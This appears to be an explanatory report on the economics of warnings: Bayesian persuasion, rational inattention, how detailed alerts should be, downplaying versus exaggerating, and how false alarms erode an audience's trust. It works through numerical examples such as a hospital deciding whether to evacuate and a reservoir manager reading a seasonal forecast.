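People who hear an alarm can often read other forecasts, ask an expert or investigate for themselves, and choose how far to go. *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) studies an audience that hears the warner at no cost and can then spend time or money to learn as much more as it likes.

Matysková and Montes find that the warner can always do its best with a rule that leaves the audience no reason to investigate. The warner can include in its own signal, at no cost, whatever the audience would have found out, so the audience reaches the same beliefs and makes the same decisions without the effort of investigating. This result assumes that research is flexible and that its cost depends only on how much it changes the audience's beliefs. In their counterexample, the audience can buy only one test of fixed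 accuracy for a fixed fee, and the warner does better by letting it buy the test.

When research costs λ per unit of mutual information, the audience protects itself without investigating only if precision is at least

(e^(C/λ) − 1) ÷ (e^(C/λ) − e^(−(L − C)/λ)).

This follows from their condition for when a person stops learning. A warner that wants people to protect themselves does best by announcing every hazard and adding false alarms until precision falls to this level.

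| Price of the audience's own research, λ | Precision needed | False-alarm rate | Periods with an alarm | Audience's gain per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research impossible | 20% | 21% | 25% | 0 |
| 40 | 43% | 7.0% | 11.7% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 64% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 86% | 0.8% | 5.8% | 3.8 |

In the running example, easier research helps the audience and hurts the warner. The warner never benefits from easier research in general either, but the audience can be hurt by it when there are more than two possible actions. Matysková and Montes prove that easier research never hurts the audience when there are two states of the world and two actions, as in the example, and the warner benefits from persuasion.

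Their counterexample has two equally likely states and a choice between strong and moderate responses to each. Both sides want the response to suit the state, but an audience certain of the state would respond strongly, and the warner wants a moderate response. The warner therefore keeps its information vague enough that the audience stays moderate. When research becomes easier, the warner has to be even vaguer, because a fairly confident audience would now investigate and then respond more strongly than the warner wants. The audience ends up doing no research and knowing less. The warner reveals everything only when research is very easy. Officials who fear panic might behave the same way, though the example is purely theoretical.

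### Paying for what you learn

The audience incurs a monitoring cost even if the source turns out to be useless. Dall'Ara gives the example of someone who searches a social media feed for news and finds only friends' updates and advertisements. Mutual-information costs apply, at rate λ, only to what the audience learns, so an empty message adds no cost, and the audience can choose to take in only part of what the warner provides. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2019) compares this to a doctor who reads some of the research a drug company has published. Her effort depends on how much she reads, not on how much the company publishes.

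Suppose an audience hears every alarm and considers letting one slip now and then, treating it as if there had been silence. Each alarm it lets slip costs it precision × L − C, the value of acting on that alarm. In return, it saves some attention. It will listen to every alarm only if

precision × L − C ≥ λ × D,

where D is the divergence between what the audience believes after an alarm and what it believes after silence. If π is the precision and s is the chance of the hazard after silence,

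D = π ln(π/s) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − s)).

The divergence D is zero if alarms and silences leave the audience with the same belief, and it grows as the two beliefs move apart. If silence guaranteed safety, s would be zero and D would be infinite. An audience with these costs will therefore never listen to every alarm from a warner that announces every hazard.

At λ = 20, the rule that produces the most protection has a precision of about 34%, and alarms sound in 9.3% of periods. Out of 1,000 periods, 50 contain a hazard. The warner announces 32 of them (a hit rate of 64%) and sounds 61 false alarms (a false-alarm rate of 6.4%). When no alarm sounds, the chance of a hazard is now 2%. Acting on an alarm is worth 14.5 to the audience, the same as the attention it would save by paying less attention.

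Announcing the 18 unannounced hazards wouldn't help. If the warner announced all 50 hazards with the same precision, alarms would sound in 14.5% of periods, and the audience would miss 36% of them. It would protect itself exactly as often as before and miss the same number of hazards. The model therefore gives a real warner no reason to withhold a warning. If some listeners find attention easier than others, announcing every hazard is probably better, because those listeners will catch more of them.

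Attention also fades gradually here, whereas with a monitoring cost it stops all at once. If the warner announces every hazard and 25% of its alarms are true, the audience acts on about one alarm in seven. Below 24%, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 16%, the audience ignores every alarm.

The warner leaves some hazards unannounced because, under the entropy formula, the last step towards certainty takes extreme effort. Jain and Whitmeyer instead base the effort of attention on the squared change in belief. If that effort lowers the audience's payoff by 100 times the average squared change, the warner's best rule announces every hazard and the audience hears every alarm, with a precision of 28% and a false-alarm rate of 14%. Under both formulas, the warner has to issue fewer false alarms than when attention takes no effort.

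In *Persuasion under costly learning*, Wei (2021) analysed a warner that always wants the same action from an audience with costs of this general type. According to Dall'Ara's summary, the best signal has only two messages, the audience pays full attention, and the warner provides more information as attention becomes harder. Matysková and Montes note that Wei also found that the audience can be worse off when attention is easier. An audience that finds listening easy will take in almost anything, even if it is of little use, so the warner need not offer much.

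The running example shows the same rise and fall. The last column subtracts the cost of attention.

| λ | Precision | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Periods with an alarm | Audience's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 21% | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 27% | 86% | 12% | 16% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 34% | 64% | 6.4% | 9.3% | 0.34 |
| 30 | 42% | 30% | 2.2% | 3.6% | 0.07 |

As the attention cost λ rises toward the cutoff at about 36, alarms become more precise and silence becomes less reliable. The claim that costly attention produces more information therefore holds only for the alarms.

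The warner can therefore issue more false alarms when it is harder for the audience to do its own research, but must issue fewer when it is harder for the audience to take in the warning. Dall'Ara contrasts the warner in Matysková and Montes's model, who provides information to discourage further attention, with the warner in his own model, who provides it to attract attention.

### Rare hazards and catastrophes

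For a hazard that strikes in 0.1% of periods, with the same costs and losses as before, the free-attention ceiling is 0.4%, so false alarms in one safe period out of 250 cancel out the savings from true alarms. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 100, the ceiling is about 50%. An alarm could then sound in half of all periods, be false 499 times out of 500, and still be worth acting on.

The free-attention formula shows why. It can be rewritten as

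f ≤ (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((L − C) ÷ C),

for a warner that announces every hazard. Making the hazard fifty times rarer cuts the ceiling to roughly a fiftieth. Making the loss a hundred times larger raises it by slightly more than a hundredfold. Attention costs change the result much more when the stakes are low.

| Attention cost | Ceiling if the loss is 100 | Ceiling if the loss is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
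| None | 0.4% | 50% |
| Monitoring cost of 1 | No rule works | 45% |
| Handling cost of 10 | 0.2% | 33% |
| Checking cost of 10 | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| Mutual information at λ = 20 | No rule works | 49% |

The last figure is the false-alarm rate under the warner's best rule. With a loss of 100, perfect warnings would save the audience only 0.08 per period, so it shouldn't pay 1 to monitor even a flawless source. With a loss of 10,000, they would save almost 10. A check that costs 10 is nearly worth making in every period, even without an alarm, so the ceiling is close to 100%.

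A warner of rare catastrophes can therefore be wrong nearly every time it sounds the alarm and still deserve attention, but this depends on estimates of the hazard's probability and the loss it would cause. If the audience puts the probability at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the ceiling on the false alarm rate drops from 50% to 5%. It drops by about as much if the audience expects a loss of 1,000 instead of 10,000. A warner that sounds the alarm in a third of safe periods is then below the ceiling by its own estimates but far above it by the audience's, so the two can disagree about whether the warnings deserve attention even if they agree on how often they are false.

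Experience does little to settle such a disagreement. After 100 periods with alarms in half of them, the audience has heard about 50 false alarms, and there is a 90% chance that the hazard has not struck. That record is almost equally likely whether the true probability is 0.1% or 0.01%, so the audience has to judge the hazard by other evidence. The formula also includes only average expense, so it doesn't account for people who can't afford to pay 20 every other period and may be unable to act on the warnings at all.

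## How much a warning should say

So far, each alarm has conveyed only that the hazard may be coming. Forecasters and doctors can usually add more, such as how bad it will be, how sure they are and what to do about it. Because attention takes effort, an audience sometimes makes better decisions when the warner leaves something out, even if the two share the same goals. If attention took no effort, a warner with those goals would pass on everything it knew, since the audience could use what helped and ignore the rest.

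Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, ask whether to give a boss all the details or an executive summary. As in the standard persuasion model, the warner commits to a rule that the audience knows. Before any message arrives, the audience decides how carefully to read and which messages to tell apart. It then forms an imperfect impression of the message it receives and decides whether to act. A more accurate impression takes more effort, with λ units of effort for each unit of mutual information.

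The warner bears none of the effort of reading, so it wants the audience to read more carefully than the audience chooses to, even if both agree about the best action in every situation. The warner can't make people concentrate, but it can choose messages that make concentrating more worthwhile.

### When to tell everything

In the running example, the audience only needs to find out whether the hazard is coming. Bloedel and Segal report, as a partial theorem, that a warner who shares the audience's goals should always disclose everything in this case. Vaguer messages would make it harder to tell whether the hazard is coming and give the audience less reason to read them.

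Full disclosure is also best if the audience has a fixed amount of attention and loses nothing by using it. For example, a duty officer may have ten minutes for the bulletin, whatever it contains. The officer will use all ten minutes, and will use them as the warner would wish because they both want the same thing. Withholding information would not help the officer and could remove something useful.

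A warner can gain by withholding information only if the audience chooses how much attention to pay and has more than one thing to learn. With three or more possible states of the world, the audience decides what to look for as well as how hard to look, and Bloedel and Segal give examples in which full disclosure is no longer best.

### A recommendation or the details

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to evacuate before a storm. Moving patients is dangerous, so evacuating can do more harm than staying. There are six equally likely situations. In three, evacuating is better, by 10, 40 or 100, and in the other three, staying is better by the same amounts.

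Because the situations are symmetrical, the standard formula for a rationally inattentive audience is simple. The hospital makes the right choice with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x/λ)),

where x is how much better the right choice is, on average, given the message. The more that depends on a message, the more carefully the hospital reads it. At λ = 20 it chooses correctly 62% of the time if the difference is 10, 88% if it is 40 and 99% if it is 100.

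The next table shows the hospital's average loss from wrong choices under three rules. With full detail, the warner reports which choice is better and by how much. With a bare recommendation, the warner reports only which is better. Under the mixed rule, the warner gives a bare recommendation when the difference is 40 or 100 and full detail when it is 10.

| Rule | Loss at λ = 10 | Loss at λ = 20 | Loss at λ = 40 |
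|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 1.1 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| Bare recommendation | 0.3 | 3.8 | 11.1 |
| Mixed rule | 0.9 | 2.6 | 8.4 |

At λ = 20, the mixed rule does best. A hospital that knows the difference is 40 chooses wrongly 12% of the time. If the same message covers differences of 40 and 100, the hospital acts as if the difference were 70 and chooses wrongly only 3% of the time. This makes it slightly less careful when the difference is 100, but it was already so careful there that the loss is smaller than the gain from extra care at 40.

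The bare recommendation leaves out too much. It also covers borderline cases, so the hospital spends effort on decisions where little is at stake and misreads 8% of all recommendations, including some where 100 is at stake. In the standard persuasion model, by contrast, a sender can always replace its messages with recommendations and get the same result.

Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, find the same pattern in their general model with two actions. The warner uses one message for medium and high stakes and fully reveals the low-stakes cases, which lie near the borderline between acting and not acting. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, a plain-language summary, Bloedel advises giving a definitive recommendation when the right choice is clear-cut and otherwise letting people study the details themselves. This improves their decisions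 and increases their total attention. In the hospital example at λ = 20, the effort of reading rises from 6.7 under full detail to 7.7 under the mixed rule.

The table suggests sending more detailed messages to busier people, even though simpler ones may seem natural. When attention takes little effort, the bare recommendation is the best of the three rules, because the hospital reads it carefully whatever is at stake. When attention takes a lot of effort, the hospital will make many mistakes under any rule, so it needs to know which decisions matter most. Bloedel and Segal also find that the warner tends to disclose more when attention takes more effort.

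"Detail" here means the number of situations the audience can distinguish, not the number of words. In the hospital example, a warning that gives one of six grades, each with its own colour, would count as full detail. Bloedel adds that with some other attention costs, even a change of colour or font can matter when the information stays the same.

### The temptation to exaggerate

The mixed rule works only if the warner sticks to it. Suppose the warner instead decides what to report after seeing the situation, and evacuating is better by 40. If it reports 40, the hospital stays by mistake 12% of the time, but this mistake becomes very unlikely if it reports 100 and the hospital believes it. Even a warner that wants only what is best for the hospital will therefore exaggerate, and the hospital will learn to discount its figures.

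Bloedel and Segal show that a warner who cannot commit can credibly convey no more than which action is better. In the hospital example, only the bare recommendation remains, which is the worst of the three rules at λ = 20. The hospital loses 3.8 instead of 2.6, even though the two sides agree on what it should do in every situation. At λ = 10, being unable to commit does no harm because the bare recommendation is the best of the three rules.

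Officials face the same temptation with any graded scale of alerts. An official who worries that people will ignore a middle grade has a reason to issue the top one instead, until the top grade means no more than "act". Publishing the wind speed or water level that triggers each grade makes exaggeration easier to catch.

### When the warner wants more action

A warner that wants more protection than its audience does can use detail to cause mistakes. Suppose the hospital should now stay in three cases out of four, and differences of 10, 40 and 100 are still equally likely on each side. A transport company that earns money from every evacuation sends the messages, and λ is 20.

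If the company sends bare recommendations, the hospital evacuates on 20.5% of occasions. When it should stay, it leaves by mistake about 2% of the time. The company can do better by still recommending evacuation without details but giving exact figures whenever staying is right. The hospital then evacuates on 25.7% of occasions, and its mistakes when it should stay rise to about 7%. Most of these mistakes happen when staying is better by only 10. The hospital leaves 17% of the time in that case, because it has so little to lose that it hardly reads the message.

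Every figure the company gives is true, and the hospital knows exactly what the company is doing. Bloedel and Segal find more generally that such a warner may distract the audience with detailed information about the states in which the two sides want different actions. Dall'Ara's warner follows a similar rule, reporting low levels exactly and using one alarm for everything above a threshold, but does so to keep people listening.

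Rules that require companies to disclose more may fail to help customers. *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* argues that a firm facing such a rule may deliberately overload its customers to hide information that matters to their finances. Limiting the number of messages can help. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) studies a sender with too few messages to describe every situation. More messages never hurt the sender, but they don't always convey more information, and the audience may be better off with fewer. In the paper's advertising example, more messages allow finer targeting, but customers may prefer less targeting.

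### Downplaying and exaggerating

In Bloedel and Segal's model, the audience has to work out what the warner's message is, whereas in a second group of models it has to work out what the evidence shows. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study a well-intentioned adviser who cares about the audience's decisions but not about the effort of making them. They prove that full information is best for every decision problem if and only if there is a single issue, meaning two possible states. With more than one issue, the adviser does better in some problems by withholding some information so that the audience attends to the rest.

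The theorem doesn't show what to withhold. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022) work this out in *Optimal Attention Management* for a teacher preparing a student for an exam, where each statement is true, false or uncertain. The student can give any answer from −1 (false) to 1 (true), with 0 meaning uncertain, and loses marks based on the squared distance from the correct answer.

A seasonal forecast for a reservoir manager has the same structure. The season will be dry (−1), normal (0) or wet (1), say with equal probability, and the manager can set the water level for any of these or for something in between. A manager who learns nothing prepares for a normal season and has an average loss of 0.67.

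Attention costs the manager κ times the squared distance between beliefs before and after learning. Lipnowski and colleagues show that the manager will pay full attention to a forecast only if, for every two neighbouring messages,

change in action ≥ √κ × distance between the beliefs they produce.

Moving from certainty of a normal season to certainty of a wet one covers a distance of √2 and changes the right action by 1. So if the forecaster reveals everything, the manager gives the forecast full attention only when κ is at most 0.5. Moving from certainty of a wet season to certainty of a dry one covers the same distance but changes the right action by 2, so some learning remains worthwhile until κ reaches 2.

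For values between 0.5 and 2, a manager with access to all the information learns whether the season leans wet or dry but doesn't try to identify a normal one. The manager then always sets the reservoir to a level suited to a fairly wet or fairly dry season, and the average loss is 0.22.

At κ = 0.6, the forecaster can reduce this loss by reporting about 7% of wet and dry seasons as normal. A forecast of "normal" then leaves a 12% chance of an extreme season, so it moves the manager's beliefs less and takes less effort to absorb, but it still changes the manager's action by a full step. The manager is just willing to attend to all three messages and makes mistakes only in the seasons the forecaster mislabels. The average loss falls to 0.04.

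| Attention cost κ | Forecaster's best policy | Loss if the forecaster tells everything | Loss under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Tell everything | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Report 7% of extreme seasons as normal | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | Report 21% of extreme seasons as normal | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 1.2 | Report every normal season as wet | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 1.8 | Report 79% of normal seasons as wet and 21% as dry | 0.22 | 0.21 |
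| Above 2 | Nothing works | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Lipnowski and colleagues call the policies at 0.6 and 0.8 downplaying and those at 1.2 and 1.8 exaggerating. With these odds, the switch comes at κ = 6/7, or about 0.86. Downplaying causes rare but large mistakes, because the manager prepares for a normal season and gets an extreme one. As attention becomes more expensive, the forecaster has to mislabel more extreme seasons to keep the manager's attention, and eventually the large mistakes become too common. Exaggerating causes more frequent but smaller mistakes. At κ = 1.2, a forecast of "wet" leads the manager to prepare for something halfway between normal and wet, which is never off by more than half a step. (Reporting normal seasons as dry would work equally well.)

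### Reading a message or studying evidence

Lipnowski and colleagues say their model suits an audience processing available data, while Bloedel and Segal's suits one deciphering direct communication. A nurse who gets a coded message on a pager mainly has to read it correctly. A security analyst with server logs, a doctor with a patient's chart, or a forecaster's client with a radar map has to work out from the data what is happening. A long written bulletin probably requires both kinds of effort.

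The difference matters most when a warner's rule involves chance. In Bloedel and Segal's model, the cost of attention has two parts:

cost of reading the message = cost of learning about the state + cost of tracking randomness in the message.

If the warner always sends the same message in the same situation, the second part is zero, and it makes no difference whether the audience's effort goes into learning the message or the state. The hospital's mixed rule meets this condition, but the forecaster's downplaying doesn't, because it randomly reports 7% of extreme seasons as normal. If the manager has to decipher the message, some of the effort goes into learning which message the forecaster happened to send, which doesn't help the manager set the water level. Deliberate false alarms have the same disadvantage. A warner that sends short coded alerts therefore has a reason to prefer fixed thresholds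 to random omissions.

The two models also differ on how much to tell busy audiences. The hospital needs more detail as paying attention becomes harder, while the reservoir manager gets the whole truth only when paying attention is easy. The results differ partly because the hospital must choose between two actions, whereas the manager can choose anything on a scale. Neither model is enough to justify a general recommendation to keep warnings simple.

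### Saving something for a second attempt

A warner with more than one chance to persuade can also hold something back the first time. Zhang illustrates this with an entrepreneur who meets an investor in a lift. Her business has an even chance of being worth $1 billion or nothing, and she wants $600 million. The investor will agree only if he thinks the chance of success is at least 60%.

If attention were unlimited, she would choose a pitch that a good business always passes and a bad one passes two times out of three. This pitch would succeed with probability 5/6, or about 83%. But it is too complicated for a lift ride, so only two shorter pitches remain.

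| Pitch | Chance a good business passes | Chance a bad business passes | Chance of investment | Investor's belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 80% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Weaker | 60% | 20% | 40% | 33% |

If she has only one attempt, she should use the stronger pitch, which succeeds half the time. If that pitch fails, a second attempt is useless because the investor's belief has fallen to 20%, and even a successful repeat would raise it only to 50%.

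If she expects a second meeting, she should start with the weaker pitch. A good business fails it fairly often, so a failure is less damaging and leaves the investor at 33%. The stronger pitch then has a 40% chance of bringing him to 67%, which is enough. Her overall chance of success is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64%.

Even if the investor is less patient after the first pitch fails and will listen only to the weaker pitch again, she succeeds 60% of the time. Part of her gain comes at his expense, because he backs more bad businesses. Before counting his time, the two-step sequence is worth $76 million to him on average, compared with $100 million for one stronger pitch.

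The warner's best rule in the running example has the same weakness as the stronger pitch. Once the audience is certain from the warner's silence that it is safe, no later message can change its mind. A warner that expects to try again can benefit from a first message that leaves the audience in some doubt if it fails. Zhang shows that the extra attempt helps only if inattention rules out some pitches, and that even unlimited attempts can't match the success rate with free attention. The entrepreneur must also be sure of a second meeting, whereas a warner with a tornado two minutes away has only one attempt.

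### Paternalism and trust

Withholding information for people's own good is open to the charge of paternalism, and the models largely support it. Lipnowski and colleagues list "paternalistic information design" among their paper's keywords. The models measure a warner's policy by the audience's decisions and leave out the effort of making them. At κ = 0.6, hiding 7% of extreme seasons cuts the reservoir manager's loss from 0.22 to 0.04, but the manager also works harder. The manager's gain from listening, net of that effort, falls from 0.31 to 0.27. The hospital's gain at λ = 20 falls from 15.2 under full detail to 14.7 under the mixed rule. Both would choose full disclosure if they could.

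The best reply is that the person who saves effort is often not the one harmed by the mistakes. When a nurse misreads an alarm, the patient suffers. Lipnowski and colleagues mention a study of trials by Lester, Persico and Visschers in which a judge decides what evidence the jury may consider and the jurors choose how much of it to examine. In some of its examples, excluding evidence leads to fewer sentencing errors. A juror may resent seeing less evidence, but the defendant has more at stake than the juror does. The reply is much weaker when a household decides whether to protect its own roof, since the household bears both the effort and the loss.

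People may also stop trusting a warner if they find out it is withholding information, but neither model depends on secrecy. The reservoir manager is more attentive only because he knows he can no longer be certain when the forecast is "normal". If the forecaster kept its rule secret, he would go on neglecting "normal" seasons, and the mislabelled ones would make his decisions worse. The forecaster should publish the rule but not the missing information. If the manager could look that up without extra effort, his average loss would return to 0.22. Other warners might also supply it. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* finds that competition can make it unprofitable for one sender to provide less.

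Even if the rule is public, the manager may stop listening after the first disaster. Under downplaying, the forecaster will sooner or later report a normal season before a flood it knew was coming. If the manager then ignores the forecasts, the loss in each season is 0.44 higher than under full disclosure, so each such season cancels the benefit of about two and a half seasons of downplaying. Neither model includes this risk, because in both the audience cannot punish a warner for what happened earlier. The hospital's mixed rule is easier to defend because, although it leaves out how much is at stake, it never leads to a message to stay when the hospital should evacuate.

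People more often propose dropping minor warnings so that the audience pays attention to major ones. Neither model supports this in general, and the warner in Bloedel and Segal's model gives the most detail about borderline cases. If a frost and a flood call for separate precautions, and reading about one makes it no harder to read about the other, dropping the frost warning won't make anyone read the flood warning more closely. If the two warnings compete for a fixed ten minutes, a rational audience that cares more about floods will already skip the frost warning.

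But both models assume that a message doesn't burden people who ignore it, and often it does. Suppose a minor alarm prevents 1 unit of harm to its audience on average, but the interruption does 2 units of harm whether or not anyone wants to hear it. Silencing it leaves the audience better off by its own standards, so the charge of paternalism no longer applies. The argument for dropping minor warnings is therefore much stronger for a bedside monitor that staff can't help hearing than for a bulletin that people can leave unopened.

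## How repeated false alarms stop an audience from checking

So far, this report has assumed that the audience knows the warner's alarm rule and can work out how precise the alarms are before hearing any. Most real audiences have to learn that precision from experience. A household that signs up for flood warnings, for example, finds out only over the years how often they come true. Each false alarm wastes a precaution and lowers the household's estimate of how likely the next alarm is to be true. If that estimate falls far enough, the household stops reading the warnings and no longer gets the experience that could correct the estimate.

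### Learning from a track record

Suppose each warning in the running example arrives as a message that takes 5 units of effort to read, which raises the precision the audience needs from 20% to 25%. The audience doesn't know the true figure, but it starts with a belief equivalent to having seen six alarms, two of them true. After t true alarms and f false ones, its estimate of the precision is

(2 + t) ÷ (6 + t + f).

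This is Bayes' rule applied to an unknown share, on the assumption that every alarm has the same chance of being true.

The estimate begins at 2/6, or 33%. One false alarm lowers it to 29% and a second to 25%, the lowest level at which reading is still worthwhile. A third lowers it to 22%, and the audience stops reading.

The warner may simply have been unlucky. Even if each alarm has a 40% chance of being true, and so is worth 15 to the audience after the effort of reading, the first three will all be false 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The audience can also stop checking later, because each true alarm allows three more false ones and a long enough run of false alarms will use up that allowance.

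| True precision | First three alarms all false | Audience stops reading sooner or later |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42% | 100% |
| 30% | 34% | 68% |
| 40% | 22% | 33% |
| 50% | 13% | 16% |
| 60% | 6% | 7% |

A new warner is most at risk of losing its audience. If the audience's starting belief were equivalent to having seen 20 true alarms in 60, its estimate would still be 33%, but it would take 21 false alarms in a row before the audience stopped paying attention. If 40% of alarms were true, the chance of ever losing the audience would then fall from 33% to less than 0.1%.

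### The inattention trap

Once the audience has stopped reading the alarms, its estimate of their precision stays at 22%. The warner may raise precision to 60% by buying better instruments or dismissing a careless forecaster, but the audience doesn't find out because the evidence is in messages it no longer opens.

An audience that underrates a warner stays wrong for longer than one that overrates it, because it stops reading the warnings and so doesn't see the evidence that would raise its estimate. An audience that overrates a warner keeps reading, sees the false alarms and lowers its estimate. Over time, good warners are therefore more likely to be underrated than bad warners are to be overrated.

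Stopping is still reasonable if the starting belief correctly describes the range of warners the audience might meet, because those that open with three false alarms then have an average precision of 22%. About 37% of them have a precision above 25% and would have been worth reading, but the audience can't tell which ones without reading on.

The trap also requires that the audience can't easily match the messages to later events. A household that ignores a flood message and is then flooded may well go back and open it. If the household looks back only after floods, it will find only the true alarms and may overrate the warner.

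### Ways out of the trap

The simplest way out of the trap is an outcome that everyone can see. People can't avoid hearing a siren, and they usually learn whether the tornado came. They can keep updating their estimate without taking shelter, and a warner with 40% precision will eventually convince them. The trap is a greater danger with an unopened email, or with a security alert that takes an hour to confirm.

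Occasional sampling also works. Suppose the audience now opens only one message in ten. One true alarm among the first three it opens is enough to bring its estimate back to 25% or more, and if 40% of the warner's alarms are true, this will happen 78% of the time. But at that rate, opening three messages requires thirty alarms, which could take decades for a rare hazard.

An audience that thinks ahead has a reason to keep reading after the third false alarm. It estimates a 22% chance that the next alarm is true, so reading the message and protecting loses 2.8 on average. But if the alarm is true, the estimate rises to 30%, and every later alarm is worth 5. That possibility adds about 1.1 for each later alarm, so the audience should read the next message if it expects at least three more after that. After a fourth false alarm, it would need to expect about eleven. A patient audience therefore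 gives up later, and on fewer good warners, but a long enough run of false alarms will still make it stop reading if it values the present even slightly more than the future.

The audience may also believe that warners change. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) analyses someone who chooses when to acquire information about a changing situation. While this person learns nothing, their belief drifts towards a long-run level, and they start learning again if it reaches a point where information is worth acquiring. In one case, someone who begins sufficiently unsure never acquires any information, while someone who begins with a firmer belief keeps acquiring it in cycles.

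The same reasoning applies to trust in a warner. If the audience thinks that agencies replace their staff and equipment, and that a typical agency is 33% precise, its estimate will drift up from 22% toward 33%. Once the estimate passes 25%, the audience will give the warner another try. If it thinks a typical agency is only 20% precise, its estimate will drift down instead, and it will never try the warner again.

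A warner can help by publishing its record. For the audience that stopped checking after three false alarms, a trusted summary that revealed the true precision would be worth about 4 units per future alarm. If the summary takes 5 units of effort to read, the benefit exceeds the effort by the second alarm. But the audience has to trust the summary and notice it, and people are unlikely to notice it if it comes in the same messages they have stopped opening.

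### Compliance as a function of the threshold

Forecasters considered the problem before economists modelled it as learning. Roulston and Smith, whose arithmetic for Aesop's villagers gave a threshold of 10%, went on to suppose that people are less patient than the arithmetic recommends. In their model, a forecaster assigns each possible event a reliable probability and issues a warning when it exceeds some threshold. The share of people who comply depends on that threshold. A low threshold means more false alarms and less compliance. They use the formula

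compliance = threshold^r,

where r measures intolerance of false alarms. If r is 0, everyone complies with every warning. If r is 1, a threshold of 60% gets 60% compliance.

The forecaster now has a reason to hold back some warnings that are worth acting on, because issuing them would make people less likely to act on the others. The best threshold is higher than the cost-loss threshold, by an amount that depends on how often the forecaster can be confident. The next table applies their formulas to the running example's cost-loss threshold of 20%. In the middle column, forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. In the last column, the hazard comes in 5% of periods and high probabilities are rare.

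| Compliance | Best threshold, evenly spread forecasts | Best threshold, rare hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (r = 0) | 20% | 20% |
| Equal to the threshold (r = 1) | 60% | 22% |
| Equal to the threshold cubed (r = 3) | 78% | 27% |

Roulston and Smith find the largest savings when protection is cheap, confident forecasts are common and people are only slightly intolerant of false alarms. Under those conditions, with a cost-loss threshold of 1%, the best warning threshold is about 30%, and using it cuts average expense by more than half. When people are very intolerant and the hazard is rare, the saving is below 5%, because such people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which the forecaster rarely has.

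Roulston and Smith compared the model with the practice of the UK Met Office, which at the time issued early warnings of severe weather at a probability of 60%. That threshold looks much too high, because protection against severe weather usually costs little compared with the potential loss. They write that intolerance of false alarms is a "possible justification". *Socio-meteorology* (2021), which models how people respond to flood predictions, goes further and claims that real warning thresholds can be justified only if the cry-wolf effect is taken into account, though it concedes that the effect's existence is still debatable. Roulston and Smith's figures support the weaker claim. Their model explains a 60% threshold for rare events only if people are highly intolerant of false alarms, and in that case raising the threshold saves little.

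The evenly spread case also exaggerates the benefits. It implies that the hazard comes half the time, so an audience that protected itself in every period would pay 20. With r at 1, the best warning threshold reduces the average expense only from 43.6 to 35.6, which is still more than 20. Roulston and Smith acknowledge that forecasts are worth less if people can make sensible decisions without them.

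People in this model don't learn from experience. Their compliance depends on the current threshold, so they start complying again as soon as the forecaster raises it. Roulston and Smith suggest that compliance may instead depend on recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time. They don't solve that version. They advise forecasters to avoid the problem by publishing probabilities, which removes the need to guess how many false alarms people will tolerate.

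### Agencies with a reputation to protect

If past false alarms matter, the warner must consider its reputation whenever it decides what to report. Suppose the audience in the worked example has heard two false alarms, so its estimate is exactly 25%, and the warner wants only what is best for the audience. The warner sees signs of a 30% chance of the hazard. An alarm now would be worth 5 to the audience, but has a 70% chance of proving false and ending the audience's attention. If the next signs will indicate a 50% chance, an alarm then will be worth 25. Sounding both alarms is worth 5 + 0.3 × 25 = 12.5 on average, while sounding only the second is worth 25. The warner should therefore understate the first danger, even though the audience would want to know about it.

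In *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020) study a general version of this problem for a public agency such as the World Health Organization. The agency privately receives early information about a harmful event that can recur, and issues warnings to persuade a stakeholder to take precautions. Its reputation is the stakeholder's belief about how accurate its information is. The agency wants the right response today but also needs the stakeholder to respond to future warnings. Alizamir and colleagues model this as a repeated persuasion game and solve it exactly.

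An agency with a low reputation downplays the danger, and downplays it more as its reputation improves. An agency with a high reputation sometimes exaggerates the danger, and does so more as its reputation gets worse. Only an agency with a moderate reputation reports everything it knows. An agency that hardly anyone believes therefore distorts less than one whose reputation is low but improving.

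The worked example explains only the downplaying, because its audience counts false alarms but ignores missed hazards. Both kinds of error can damage a reputation for accuracy. Alizamir and colleagues attribute both kinds of misreporting to the agency's concern for its future reputation, and suggest that this concern could explain some of the false alarms and omissions seen in practice.

In early 2020, critics said the World Health Organization had waited too long to declare COVID-19 an international emergency. In a commentary on the model, de Véricourt thought it was too early to say whether concern for reputation explained the delay. He reported some supporting evidence that agencies have such incentives, but said only robust econometric studies could confirm or refute the findings. He also cautioned against treating every strategic omission as misbehaviour, since some may benefit society.

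There is better evidence that individuals hold back warnings for fear of being wrong. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found them reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. Participants expected people to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources if the danger didn't materialise. The result held for natural, technological and financial risks. It supports the claim that people have this motive for downplaying risks, but the studies didn't test how downplaying changes as a reputation rises or falls.

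### Adversaries who can wait

Unlike a storm, a terrorist who learns that the public is on alert can postpone the attack. *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations* (Bakshi and Pinker, 2018) models this as a game over time between a defender who issues warnings and a terrorist who decides when to strike. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

A successful warning makes the terrorist wait, and the public sees that nothing happened. If people mistake this for a false alarm, they respond less to the next warning, and the terrorist then faces a less prepared public. In the worked example, a warner could be right about three planned attacks and deter all three, but still have the public stop paying attention to its warnings.

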